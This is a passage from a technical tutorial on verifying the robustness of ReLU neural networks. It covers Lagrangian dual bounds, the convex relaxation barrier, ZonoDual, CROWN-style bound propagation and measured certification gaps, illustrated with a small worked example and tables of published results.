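Each step adds these residuals, times a step size, to the multipliers. For example, if z* is above the weighted sum it should equal, its multiplier rises, which increases the penalty on high values of z.

The next table applies this to the small network, starting from μ = 0 with λ = (1, 1, −1). When several values attain the minimum, any of them gives a valid supergradient. The outputs have zero coefficients, so we can choose a* = max(0, z*), which makes the residuals for λ zero and leaves λ unchanged.

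| Step size used | μ | z* | x* | Residual for μ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | (0, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 2, 0) | c − 4 |
| 1/4 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (2, 2, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1, −1) | c − 3 |
| 1/4 | (3/4, 3/4, −1/4) | (−2, −2, 0) | (1, 0) | (−3, −3, −1) | c − 4.25 |
| 1/12 | (1/2, 1/2, −1/3) | (2, 2, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1, −1) | c − 2.67 |

The second step makes the bound worse than it was at the start. A supergradient step moves closer to the best multipliers if the step size is small enough, but the bound can still fall. Implementations therefore reduce the step size over time, and they can keep the best bound found so far.

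With c = 3.5, the first step already gives 0.5, which proves the property, so a verifier can stop there. Dvijotham and colleagues call this an anytime method. They also suggest using it for the intermediate bounds by replacing the margin with one neuron's pre-activation, running the ascent for as long as time allows, and using the result as a new limit for that neuron.

Each step multiplies by the transposed weight matrices to get the coefficients and by the weight matrices to get the residuals, much like one backward and one forward pass through the network. Deep-learning software does both quickly on graphics processors (GPUs) and can exploit the repeated weights in convolutional layers, whereas a standard LP solver usually treats such a layer as a general matrix.

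Bunel and colleagues point out that many LP methods give a valid bound only once they reach the optimum. The dual simplex method, which commercial solvers use, can stop earlier with a valid bound, but its iterations are so slow that stopping early usually leaves the bound loose. The LP solver does reach T exactly, however, while supergradient ascent only approaches it and needs a well-chosen step size.

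### Why the dual cannot beat the triangle LP

Although this dual starts from the exact problem, with the true ReLU instead of the triangle relaxation, its best bound on the small network is c − 2, the same as the LP bound T. Dvijotham and colleagues proved that the two bounds are equal for every ReLU network, provided that both use the same intermediate bounds.

This is because a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the set's convex hull. To apply this, we introduce a variable s = max(0, z). The pair (z, s) then lies on the graph of the ReLU, and the penalty λ(a − max(0, z)) becomes λ(a − s). With the multipliers fixed, the Lagrangian is linear in all its variables.

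For each unstable neuron, we can therefore let (z, s) range over the whole triangle instead of the bent line without changing D. The minimum over a triangle occurs at a corner, and all three corners are on the bent line.

After this replacement, D(μ, λ) is the Lagrangian bound of the triangle LP, which has the equations z = Wa + b and a = s, and triangles in place of ReLUs. By strong duality, the best multipliers for a linear program give its exact minimum, so the largest D(μ, λ) is T.

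Dvijotham and colleagues reach the same result by direct calculation. They write the dual of the triangle LP with two non-negative multipliers for each unstable neuron, one for the lower sides of the triangle and one for the upper side. They then eliminate one of the two in closed form, which again leaves a comparison of the values at l, 0 and u for each neuron.

This result means that their bound could at best equal a known one on ReLU networks, so they tested networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid. These require changing only the one-variable minimisation in the dual. For pixel changes of up to about 2/255, and with 300 seconds for each pair of image and wrong label, their bounds on the error rate nearly matched the errors an attack found.

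### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues extended the equality to other activation functions and to a family of methods. They considered relaxations that replace each activation function with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound over the neuron's interval. They proved in their first theorem that any such relaxation has the same value as its dual, as long as neither bound becomes infinitely steep. Taking the dual therefore cannot give a tighter bound than the relaxation itself.

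By the second theorem, the dual of the original nonconvex problem has the same optimal value as the dual of the tightest relaxation in the family, which for ReLUs is the triangle relaxation. Together, the two theorems put the same limit on methods that relax the problem directly, take the dual of a relaxation, or take the dual of the exact problem. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. For a ReLU network, its value is T.

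The second theorem requires each layer to be "non-interactive", meaning that no two outputs of the activation step depend on the same pre-activation. ReLU layers always meet this condition because each neuron has its own pre-activation. Max-pooling layers meet it only if their windows don't overlap. The theorem covers functions with a jump, such as the step function, because the sides of the step's convex hull still have finite slopes.

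The barrier also depends on the intermediate bounds, so a method can beat one triangle LP by using tighter intervals and still be limited by the barrier in general. Salman and colleagues compute the intervals layer by layer with the same kind of relaxation, which fixes a single value of T for the whole family.

The theorem covers methods that relax each activation function separately over its interval. It doesn't apply to relaxations that describe several neurons together or to methods that split a neuron into its two phases.

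Two verifiers limited by the same barrier can still approach it at very different speeds. Bunel and colleagues keep T as the target but change the dual so that the same multipliers give a better bound.

### Lagrangian decomposition

One method adapts a technique that Guignard and Kim published in 1987. It splits the network into blocks that overlap in a few variables, gives each block its own copy of those variables, and penalises differences between the copies.

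The first block contains the input region and the first weighted sum. Each later block contains one layer of ReLUs, relaxed to triangles, and the weighted sum that follows it. The pre-activations z⁽ᵏ⁾ are the output of one block and the input to the next. Let zA⁽ᵏ⁾ be the copy in the earlier block and zB⁽ᵏ⁾ the copy in the later one. The triangle LP then minimises the margin over all the blocks, subject to zA⁽ᵏ⁾ = zB⁽ᵏ⁾ for every k.

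Dropping these equations and penalising them gives the bound

Q(μ) = the minimum of y + Σₖ μ⁽ᵏ⁾·(zB⁽ᵏ⁾ − zA⁽ᵏ⁾) over all the blocks.

Any μ again gives a valid bound, and the minimum splits into one problem for each block. In the first block, each input is set to one end of its range, as before. In the others, we substitute the weighted sum into the penalty, which leaves μz − va for each neuron, with the same v as in the first dual. For an unstable neuron, the minimum over the triangle is at a corner, so it is the smallest of μl, 0 and (μ − v)u.

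This is the pre-activation term of the first dual with λ replaced by v. Decomposition therefore needs one multiplier per neuron instead of two, because the backward pass computes the other.

Bunel and colleagues prove that Q(μ) is never below D(μ, λ), whatever λ is. The proof compares what the two duals minimise for a single neuron. The first dual finds the minimum of

μz − λ max(0, z)

and, separately, the minimum of

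(λ − v)a,

where a may take any value in its range, even one that doesn't match z. Decomposition requires a = max(0, z) at the corners, so it finds the minimum of the sum of the two expressions. The minimum of a sum is never lower than the sum of the separate minima.

If λ = v, the second expression disappears and the two bounds are equal, so Q(μ) is the best bound the first dual can give with this μ. Both duals therefore have the same maximum, T.

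The difference can be large before λ reaches its best value. On the small network with μ = (1/2, 1/2, −1) and λ = 0, the outputs contribute −2, −2 and 0 to the first dual. The pre-activations contribute the minima of z₁/2, z₂/2 and −z₃, each of which is −1. The inputs contribute nothing, so the bound is c − 7, which is 3 below interval arithmetic. The bound is loose because the first neuron has mismatched values, z₁ = −2 in one term and a₁ = 2 in the other, and the second neuron has the same conflict. Decomposition with the same μ sets v = (1, 1, −1) automatically and gives c − 2.

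This example uses the first dual as Bunel and colleagues restate it, with λ free in every layer. The original version, by Dvijotham and colleagues, substitutes the last layer of ReLUs into the margin, which fixes λ at −g for that layer. With one hidden layer, the original version therefore also gives c − 2. In a deeper network, the earlier layers keep a free λ, and the best λ changes whenever the next layer's μ changes. A solver for the first dual then needs further steps to reach the new best λ, while decomposition recomputes it every time.

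### Two solvers

The first solver of Bunel and colleagues is supergradient ascent on Q. At each step it adds a multiple of zB − zA to μ, adapting the step sizes with Adam, an update rule common in neural network training. It starts from the multipliers of a faster method by Wong and Kolter, rather than from zero. That method produces a looser bound in one backward pass. Bunel and colleagues show that Q at these multipliers equals Wong and Kolter's bound, so the ascent starts from a bound that is already useful.

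This solver's weakness is that the minimising values jump from corner to corner. In the small network, z₁ went from 2 to −2 when its multiplier changed by 1/4. No optimal solution of the triangle LP has both of the first two neurons at corners of their triangles, so the jumps don't stop by themselves and only the shrinking step size controls them.

The second solver, a proximal method, adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian:

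Σₖ ‖zB⁽ᵏ⁾ − zA⁽ᵏ⁾‖² / (2ηₖ),

where ηₖ is a positive number. With this term, the minimising copies can lie inside their triangles as well as at the corners. The solver alternates between two updates. It adjusts the copies to lower the penalised margin, then adds (zB − zA)/η to μ. A larger η makes the changes in μ smaller.

The quadratic term links neighbouring blocks, so the minimum no longer has a closed formula. The solver approximates it with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which replaces the quadratic function with a linear approximation, finds the corner that minimises the approximation, and moves part of the way there. Finding the corner takes the same computation as evaluating Q. The best step size for this part has an exact formula, so the user doesn't need to choose it, but must still choose η.

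The verifier remains sound even if this minimum is inexact, because the solver uses the copies only to improve μ and then computes the final bound as Q(μ), which is valid for every μ.

### Measured speed and tightness

Bunel and colleagues first compared bounds on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, trained on PGD attacks with pixel changes of up to 8/255 and tested at 12/255. They gave the three dual solvers equal average time and measured how far each solver's bounds fell below the optimum Gurobi found for the same relaxation. Supergradient ascent on the decomposition gave consistently tighter bounds than ascent on the first dual, and the proximal solver's bounds were tighter still on average. Stopping Gurobi early made its bounds much worse without saving a comparable amount of time.

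They also applied the theorem directly, by running the ascent on the first dual and inserting the resulting μ into Q. This improved most bounds, but optimising Q from the start gave better bounds in the vast majority of cases. The advantage of decomposition was larger on a network trained without defence, where the first dual was still rather loose for some images after 1,040 iterations.

The solvers also differ in how long one iteration takes. In a second experiment, 260 iterations on the first dual took about as long as 160 supergradient iterations on the decomposition or 100 proximal ones. The experiment ran the solvers inside a branch-and-bound verifier on three convolutional networks, with a limit of one hour per property. The table gives the average time and the share of properties that timed out.

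| Method for the lower bounds | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle LP, Gurobi | 1,589 s, 10.6% | 2,912 s, 50.7% | 3,007 s, 54.0% |
| First dual, supergradient | 427 s, 6.5% | 1,049 s, 20.0% | 509 s, 9.6% |
| Decomposition, supergradient | 377 s, 5.8% | 920 s, 18.0% | 390 s, 7.2% |
| Decomposition, proximal | 369 s, 5.8% | 891 s, 18.0% | 385 s, 6.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from replacing the LP solver with any of the duals. Switching from the first dual to decomposition saves another 12% of the time on the base network and 23% on the deep one.

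The dual solvers needed more subproblems because their bounds were looser. On the base network, the proximal solver averaged 4,569 subproblems and Gurobi 1,343, partly because Gurobi timed out more often. Dividing the average times by these counts gives roughly 0.08 seconds per subproblem for the proximal solver and 1.2 seconds for Gurobi. On the deep network, the same calculation gives 0.23 and 10 seconds.

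The hardware accounts for some of this difference. Gurobi ran on one processor core and solved the subproblems one after another, while the dual solvers ran on a GPU and handled 200 to 300 at once. Bunel and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because running in parallel is one of their method's main advantages. The measurements therefore show how each method performs on hardware that suits it and don't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

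### Zonotopes in place of intervals

Both duals assume that the pre-activations in a layer can vary independently over their intervals, and this assumption is what ties them to the barrier. Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues (2022) remove part of it in *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification*. Their method, ZonoDual, keeps the decomposition but replaces each layer's box of intervals with a zonotope, the set of all points

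centre + Ey, with every entry of y in [−1, 1],

where E is a fixed matrix. A box is the special case in which E is diagonal. A general zonotope can also record that some neurons rise and fall together.

In the small network, the set of possible pre-activations (z₁, z₂, z₃) is exactly a zonotope, because they equal x₁(1, 1, 1) + x₂(1, −1, 0). Minimising over this set with the true ReLUs would give the exact answer, c − 1, but this is the same as solving the original problem. Jordan and colleagues prove that minimising over a whole layer's zonotope is in general as hard as verifying a network with one hidden layer, which is NP-hard.

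They therefore divide each layer into small groups of neurons, usually pairs, and keep the dependence only within each group. For a pair, the zonotope is a polygon. The minimum occurs at a corner, at a point where the boundary crosses an axis, or at the origin, so the candidates are quick to list.

Now we pair the first two neurons and leave the third unpaired. As x₁ and x₂ vary, the pair (z₁, z₂) fills the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, which has half the area of the square that the intervals allow. With μ = (1/2, 1/2, −1), the pair contributes −(|z₁| + |z₂|)/2, whose minimum is −1 over the diamond, compared with −2 over the square. The third neuron and the inputs contribute nothing, as before, so the bound is c − 1. This is the exact minimum and is 1 above the barrier, using the same multipliers that gave c − 2.

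The bound depends on which neurons we pair. If we pair the first neuron with the third instead, no multipliers give a bound above c − 2. ZonoDual uses simple rules to look for pairs whose polygons are as unlike rectangles as possible.

After dual ascent with pairs, the method can merge them into larger groups, often only in the last layers, and solve each group with a mixed-integer program. It may do this only once, at the end, to improve the final bound. The solver can stop early, because any lower bound on a group's minimum keeps the total bound valid. In one test on a fully connected MNIST network, 1,000 iterations with pairs gave a bound of −16.52 after 6 seconds. Evaluating the same multipliers with larger groups raised the bound to −11.73 after 7.4 seconds. Another 50 steps with mixed-integer programs raised it only to −10.95, by which time 161 seconds had passed. Evaluating even larger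 groups then raised it to −5.63 in another 8 seconds.

Jordan and colleagues report that ZonoDual is both tighter and faster than the triangle LP, but their timings support the claim about speed in only one setting. When they bounded the output of an MNIST network with 5,196 neurons using quickly computed intermediate bounds, the LP took 4.8 seconds on average, ZonoDual with pairs took 10.9, and the version with mixed-integer programs took 23.1. When they first tightened the bounds on every neuron, solving LPs for all of them took 2,132 seconds, while using the proximal decomposition for the intermediate neurons and ZonoDual for the output took 52.

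How many more images ZonoDual verifies depends heavily on the network. On a small convolutional MNIST network with pixel changes of up to 0.12, ZonoDual verified 52.6% of the images, compared with 16.6% for the proximal decomposition, and took 38 seconds instead of 6. On a fully connected network with eight layers of 100 neurons and pixel changes of up to 0.026, the share rose only from 19.1% to 21.8%.

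β-CROWN, a verifier that combines a faster bound with splitting, verified 72.7% on the convolutional network in 7 seconds, according to figures that Jordan and colleagues took from the β-CROWN paper. They used ZonoDual without splitting, so the comparison doesn't show how well ZonoDual would work inside a search. But they doubt that it would overtake β-CROWN, because a search may have to bound millions of subproblems and β-CROWN bounds each one much faster.

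## Fast bounds from one backward pass

Supergradient ascent takes many steps to find good multipliers, while bound propagation computes them from a formula. A single backward pass runs from the margin to the input, replacing each unstable ReLU with a straight line. This gives a valid lower bound without a solver, though the bound is often below the triangle LP's minimum, T.

### One line below each ReLU

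The triangle has one upper side and two lower sides, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z. If a neuron's output has a negative coefficient in the margin, the worst case is the upper side, which is a single linear function of z. If the coefficient is positive, the worst case is max(0, z), whose active piece depends on the input. The LP needs a solver because it has to find one input that is worst for all the neurons together.

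Bound propagation replaces the two lower sides with one line through the origin,

a ≥ αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1.

The lower bound a ≥ αz is valid for every slope α between 0 and 1, because it is a weighted average of a ≥ z and a ≥ 0, with weights α and 1 − α. The line a = αz lies below the ReLU by (1 − α)z when z is positive and by α|z| when z is negative. With α = 1/2 and z = −2, for example, the bound allows an output of −1, although a ReLU's output is never negative.

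### The pass, layer by layer

The pass maintains a linear lower bound on the margin y = g·a⁽ᴷ⁾ + c and rewrites that bound in terms of earlier and earlier layers. Let h⁽ᵏ⁾ be the coefficients of the outputs a⁽ᵏ⁾, q⁽ᵏ⁾ the coefficients of the pre-activations z⁽ᵏ⁾, and d the constant term. The pass starts with h⁽ᴷ⁾ = g and d = c, then takes two steps for each layer k from K down to 1.

1. It replaces each output with a line in z. The sign of the coefficient h selects the line, as the table shows.
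2. It substitutes the weighted sum z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾. This gives h⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾ᵀq⁽ᵏ⁾ and adds q⁽ᵏ⁾·b⁽ᵏ⁾ to d.

| Neuron | Line used | Coefficient q of z | Added to d |
|---|---|---|---|
| l ≥ 0 | a = z | h | 0 |
| u ≤ 0 | a = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| unstable, h ≥ 0 | lower | αh | 0 |
| unstable, h < 0 | upper | hu/(u − l) | −hul/(u − l) |

The last entry is negative. Its size is |h| times the triangle's largest vertical error, u|l|/(u − l).

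After the first layer, the bound depends only on the input:

y ≥ h⁽⁰⁾·x + d for every x in the region.

If the region is a box with centre x̂ and half-width ε, each input goes to whichever end of its range lowers the sum. The minimum is therefore

B = h⁽⁰⁾·x̂ − ε‖h⁽⁰⁾‖₁ + d,

where the ℓ₁ norm ‖h⁽⁰⁾‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. To get an upper bound on y, one runs the same pass on −y and changes the sign of the result.

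*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) proves that this procedure is sound for any activation function that lies between two known lines over [l, u], including tanh and the sigmoid. The paper's method, CROWN, also covers regions defined by other norms, for which only the ℓ₁ norm in the last formula changes.

### The bound for the small network

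In the small network, g = (−1, −1, 1), so the first two neurons get their upper lines and the third gets its lower line:

a₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1, a₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, a₃ ≥ αx₁.

Substituting these into the margin cancels x₂ and leaves

y ≥ c − 2 − (1 − α)x₁.

The right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = 1, where it equals c − 3 + α. With c = 2.5, the exact minimum is 1.5, and the slope determines whether the pass proves the property.

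| Slope α | Linear bound on the margin | Bound over the box | Value for c = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | c − 2 − x₁ | c − 3 | −0.5 |
| 1/2 | c − 2 − x₁/2 | c − 2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | c − 2 | c − 2 | 0.5 |

Only slopes above 1/2 give a positive bound. A slope of 1 gives the LP bound because the lower bound a₃ ≥ x₁ cancels the x₁ term from the two upper lines.

### A point in the LP's dual

In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) showed that a single backward pass through a slightly modified network computes a feasible solution of the dual of the triangle LP, and therefore a lower bound on T.

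The Lagrangian decomposition shows why this works. Setting its multipliers to μ = −q gives μ = (1/2, 1/2, −α) for the small network. Slopes α = 0 and α = 1 therefore give the multipliers (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1/2, −1). The dual bounds for these multipliers were c − 3 and c − 2, the same as the bounds from the backward pass.

An unstable neuron whose output has coefficient h contributes the smallest of μl, 0 and (μ + h)u to the dual bound. If h is negative, this contribution is largest at μ = −hu/(u − l), the multiplier that the upper line gives. If h is positive, the maximum contribution is zero, reached at every μ between −h and 0, and the slope α selects one of these values, μ = −αh. The pass therefore maximises each neuron's own contribution, regardless of the effect on earlier layers. Salman and colleagues call this approach greedy.

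The published formulas are easy to misread. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) prints a minimum in the optimisation over slopes, where a lower bound needs a maximum. Salman and colleagues swap the coefficients of the upper and lower lines in one sentence of their derivation. Wong and Kolter write the slope term with a minus sign in their theorem but a plus sign in an appendix.

### Rules for choosing the slope

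Wong and Kolter allow any slope between 0 and 1, but in practice they use u/(u − l), the slope of the upper line. Weng and colleagues' Fast-Lin and the verifier DeepZ use the same slope. The two lines are then parallel, so the relaxed region is a parallelogram with area u|l|, twice that of the triangle.

With parallel lines, the coefficient of z is hu/(u − l) whatever the sign of h. The upper and lower bounds on the margin then differ only in their constants, so one set of matrix products gives both.

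CROWN and the verifier DeepPoly drop the requirement that the lines be parallel. They choose each neuron's slope from its interval, to keep the line close to the ReLU. If we measure closeness by area, the region between the line and the ReLU has area

αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2.

This expression is linear in α, so it is smallest at slope 1 if u > |l| and at slope 0 if u < |l|. The resulting region is never larger than the parallelogram. Zhang and colleagues report that adaptive slopes raised the certified lower bound on the smallest harmful input change by up to 26% compared with Fast-Lin.

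A smaller area doesn't always give a better bound on the margin. The third neuron of the small network has the interval [−1, 1], so every slope gives the same area, but the bound ranges from c − 3 to c − 2 depending on the slope. The bound from the area rule therefore depends on how an implementation breaks ties.

The rule can also choose the wrong slope outright. Suppose we shrink the region so that x₁ lies in [−1, 0.5]. The first two pre-activations then lie in [−2, 1.5], and the pass gives

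y ≥ c − 12/7 − (6/7 − α)x₁.

| Slope of the third neuron | How it is chosen | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | smallest area | c − 2.14 |
| 1/3 | parallel to the upper line | c − 1.98 |
| 1 | the side a ≥ z | c − 1.86 |
| 6/7 | best for this margin | c − 1.71 |

The area rule gives the worst bound of the four. The best slope, 6/7, removes x₁ from the bound and matches the triangle LP's value for this region.

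No rule that chooses the slope from l and u alone can be best for every margin. In the original region, slope 1 is best for the small network's margin. But if the margin were a₃ alone, the pass would give a lower bound of −α, so slope 0 would be exact and slope 1 would give −1, which is worse than the 0 from interval arithmetic. A verifier can compute both bounds and keep the higher one.

### Optimising the slopes

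Xu and colleagues choose the slopes by gradient ascent on the bound B, a method now called α-CROWN. Deep-learning software differentiates B with respect to every slope. Each step moves the slopes in the direction that raises B and resets any slope that leaves [0, 1] to the nearer end. In the original small network, the derivative is 1 everywhere, so the ascent moves α up to 1. Like supergradient ascent, the method can stop at any step.

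If the backward pass and the LP use the same intermediate bounds, the best slopes give exactly T. This follows from Wong and Kolter's theorem that the LP's dual can be written as a maximisation over the slopes alone.

Multipliers outside the range that the pass uses don't improve the bound. If we move one neuron's μ outside that range, the neuron's own contribution falls by |l| or u per unit of change, depending on the direction. The earlier layers' contribution can rise by at most the same amount, provided that their relaxation already keeps z within [l, u]. This holds when l and u come from interval arithmetic, backward passes or LPs over the same region.

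The backward pass can give a looser lower bound than the LP after a verifier fixes a neuron's phase. Suppose the third neuron is fixed as off, which restricts the inputs to x₁ ≤ 0. If the other limits stay the same, the LP uses this restriction and gives c − 2. The backward pass sets a₃ to zero but still lets x₁ go up to 1, so it gives c − 3. No slope is left to optimise, because the other two neurons use their upper lines. Xu and colleagues note that the two methods stop being equivalent here, and β-CROWN adds multipliers for the fixed phases.

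Gradient ascent may also fail to find the best slopes. With one hidden layer, B is concave in the slopes, but with several, the slopes of successive layers multiply each other and B need not be concave. Xu and colleagues do not guarantee that gradient ascent reaches the optimum.

They tested the effect of optimisation in a branch-and-bound verifier on convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of one hour per property. The table gives average times in seconds. In the last two columns the verifier processes many subproblems at once on a GPU.

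| Test set | LP bounds | Fixed slopes | Optimised slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base network, easy | 522 | 587 | 12 |
| Base network, medium | 1,335 | 1,470 | 42 |
| Base network, hard | 2,875 | 3,014 | 634 |
| Wide network | 3,326 | 3,457 | 375 |
| Deep network | 2,855 | 2,999 | 82 |

With fixed slopes, the GPU verifier was slightly slower than the LP-based one on every set, because the looser bounds cancelled out the faster computation. Optimised slopes made it 4.5 to 44 times faster than the LP-based verifier. In the same experiments, optimised slopes were clearly faster than the Lagrangian decomposition of Bunel and colleagues on the deep network, where the decomposition took 230 seconds, and about as fast on the hard set, where it took 628 seconds.

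The top tools in VNN-COMP still use bound propagation for their subproblems.

### When the pass beats an LP

Xu and colleagues also claim that optimised slopes can give a tighter bound than an LP with fixed intermediate bounds. A verifier can compute the intermediate bounds with backward passes too, which makes l and u functions of the slopes in earlier layers. Gradient ascent on those slopes can then shrink the triangles and improve the final bound. An LP solver can't do this, because the problem stops being linear when l and u become variables.

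We can check the claim by adding a layer to the small network with c = 1.5. Its margin y feeds one more neuron, a₄ = ReLU(−y), and the new margin is 1 − a₄. Since y is never below 0.5, a₄ is always 0 and the exact minimum of the new margin is 1.

The new pre-activation, −y, needs limits. We take −2 as the lower limit, as the triangle LP gives. The upper limit comes from the backward pass on y:

u = −(c − 3 + α) = 1.5 − α.

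In the new margin, a₄ has a negative coefficient, so the pass uses its upper line and then substitutes the bound on y:

1 − a₄ ≥ 1 − u(2 − y)/(u + 2) ≥ 1 − u(3.5 − α)/(u + 2).

If the verifier computes u once, with slope 0, and keeps it at 1.5, the bound is −0.5 + 3α/7. The best slope, α = 1, gives −0.07, which is also the LP's minimum with these limits, so neither method proves the property.

If the verifier recomputes u whenever α changes, u + 2 equals 3.5 − α and the bound simplifies to 1 − u = α − 0.5. At α = 1 the bound is 0.5, which proves the property and exceeds the LP bound by 0.57.

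The claim is therefore correct, and it doesn't contradict the barrier. An LP rebuilt with the improved bound, u = 0.5, also gives 0.5. Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern in their example. The bound from the pass started far below that of the initial LP and rose above it during the ascent, but a new LP with the optimised intermediate bounds was slightly tighter than the pass. Joint optimisation also can't beat an LP whose intermediate bounds are each computed by a separate LP. Those bounds are at least as tight in the first layer, so the triangles there are at least as small, and the same then holds for each later layer in turn.

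### Cost in layers and neurons

For fully connected layers of n neurons, the final pass multiplies one vector by K weight matrices, which takes about Kn² multiplications. The intermediate bounds take much longer because the verifier must run a pass from every pre-activation back to the input. It can process a whole layer at once by multiplying matrices by matrices, but layer k still needs about (k − 1)n³ multiplications for its lower limits, so the total grows as K²n³. Salman and colleagues likewise describe the time as quadratic in the number of layers.

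For a network with 1,000 inputs and ten hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, the final backward pass takes about 10 million multiplications, while computing lower bounds for the intermediate neurons takes 45 billion. If α-CROWN optimises the intermediate bounds too, it repeats this larger computation at every step. Xu and colleagues used 100 steps for the first bound and 10 for each subproblem. They estimate that the method is still one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving an LP.

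Interval arithmetic avoids the matrix products, but its bounds can be far looser. In Wong and Kolter's example of a random network with four hidden layers, one output ranges from 1.81 to 1.85 over a small input region. Their relaxation gave bounds close to this range, while interval arithmetic gave −11.68 to 13.47. Much of the difference comes from stable neurons, which the backward pass replaces with exact equations so that their coefficients can cancel before it applies the input limits.

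Weng and colleagues compared the size of the input change that Fast-Lin and LP-based methods could each certify. On larger networks, Fast-Lin's values were within 35% of the LP values, usually within about 10%, and it computed them 33 to 14,000 times faster. Zhang and colleagues needed about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 neurons.

These methods are sound in exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a computed bound can be slightly too high. Salman and colleagues note that DeepZ and DeepPoly account for rounding.

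### The bound as a training loss

Wong and Kolter developed their bound mainly to train networks. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the network's scores are on the training images. Wong and Kolter instead adjust the weights to lower an upper bound on the worst loss in a box around each image.

For each wrong class j, the pass gives a lower bound Bⱼ on the margin between the correct class and j. Suppose we give the correct class a score of 0 and each wrong class a score of −Bⱼ. No input in the box can make the wrong classes look better than this relative to the correct one. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, depends only on differences between scores and rises with the scores of the wrong classes. Its value at these substitute scores,

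ln(1 + Σⱼ e^(−Bⱼ)),

is therefore at least as high as the loss at any input in the box.

If we treat the small network with c = 2.5 as a two-class classifier, its true worst-case loss is ln(1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 0.20. Slope 1 gives an upper bound of 0.47 on this loss, and the parallel line gives 0.69. Training can reduce the upper bound by making the network more robust or the relaxation tighter.

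Every operation in the pass, including the computation of the intermediate bounds, is differentiable almost everywhere, so standard training software can adjust the weights to reduce the limit. Some training runs with a pixel change of 0.1 failed to converge. Starting with a change of 0.05 and raising it to 0.1 over the first half of training fixed all the failures that Wong and Kolter saw. Training a small digit classifier this way took about five hours on one GPU, 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

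The same bound can screen inputs after training, when the correct class is unknown. The verifier computes lower bounds on the margins between the class that the network predicts and the others. If all the bounds are positive, the network gives every input within ε the same label, so the image can't be an adversarial example made by changing a differently labeled image by at most ε. If any bound is negative, the verifier flags the image, which may be a false alarm.

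## Measured gaps between exact, linear and dual bounds

The exact program, the triangle LP and the backward pass give different bounds on the same margin. We can work out the differences by hand for the small network, but they have to be measured on trained networks. In 2019, Salman and colleagues measured these differences on image classifiers, some small enough for a MIP solver to decide most of the test images. Their results separate the precision a verifier loses by relaxing the ReLUs from any further precision it loses by solving the relaxed problem only approximately.

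### Three verifiers

The experiment compared three ways of computing a lower bound from the triangle relaxation:

- The greedy dual is Wong and Kolter's backward pass. It computes both the intermediate bounds and the bound on the margin.
- The last-layer LP keeps the greedy intermediate bounds but solves the final triangle LP exactly.
- The full LP solves LPs for the limits of every neuron, then for every margin.

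The full LP gives the best bound that the convex relaxation barrier allows. The greedy dual can be looser because its multipliers for the margin aren't optimal and because its intermediate bounds are wider. Both result from incomplete optimisation, since computing each intermediate bound is itself a verification problem, which the backward pass solves greedily. The last-layer LP shows how much each contributes.

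Salman and colleagues also ran a PGD attack and the exact verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, with a one-hour limit on the MIP solver.

The full LP takes a lot of computing time. Salman and colleagues estimate that a network with 10,000 neurons needs about 100,000 LPs for ten images, which would take 11 days on one machine at ten seconds per LP. They ran about 100 million jobs, so their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years.

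### Certified error on MNIST

The first experiment used the MNIST test set and networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each verifier gives an upper limit on the adversarial error, because any image it can't certify counts as a possible failure. The exact verifier gives a range when it runs out of time on some images. The last two columns are differences in percentage points.

| Training | Pixel change | Exact error | Full LP | Greedy dual | Exact to LP | LP to greedy |
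|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% | 12.9–16.3 | 8.7 |
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% | 17.0–45.3 | 10.2 |
| PGD attacks | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% | 27.2–45.3 | 9.8 |
| Dual bound | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Dual bound | 0.2 | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| Dual bound | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% | 0.3 | 6.7 |

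For the PGD-trained network, the relaxation accounts for at least 27 points of the total gap and incomplete optimisation for fewer than 10. Salman and colleagues tested seven combinations of network and pixel change in which the network was not trained on the dual bound. The relaxation accounted for the larger part of the gap in all seven, even if the network misclassifies some perturbed version of every image that the exact verifier left undecided. The two parts were closest for a PGD-trained network at a pixel change of 0.03, with at least 4.3 points from the relaxation and 3.4 from incomplete optimisation.

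Training on the dual bound reverses the order at larger pixel changes. At a pixel change of 0.3, the network is robust on 40.15% of the test images, the full LP certifies 39.83%, and the greedy dual certifies 33.15%. At 0.4, the greedy dual fails to certify more than a quarter of the robust images, and the full LP fails on fewer than 3%.

Better multipliers and intermediate bounds could recover most of the loss on the dual-trained networks at 0.2 and above, without a tighter relaxation. α-CROWN, published a year later, optimises both. On the PGD-trained network at 0.1, however, even perfect optimisation would leave the certified error at 61.59%.

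These percentages count uncertified images and don't measure how far each margin bound is from the exact value. An image becomes uncertified only when its bound drops to zero or below, so the same loss of precision affects more images when many margins are close to zero. The percentages also can't exceed 100%, so two methods must give similar results when the tighter one certifies almost no images. For the normally trained network at 0.05, the full LP leaves 97.95% of images uncertified and the greedy dual leaves 99.39%.

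### What the time limit leaves open

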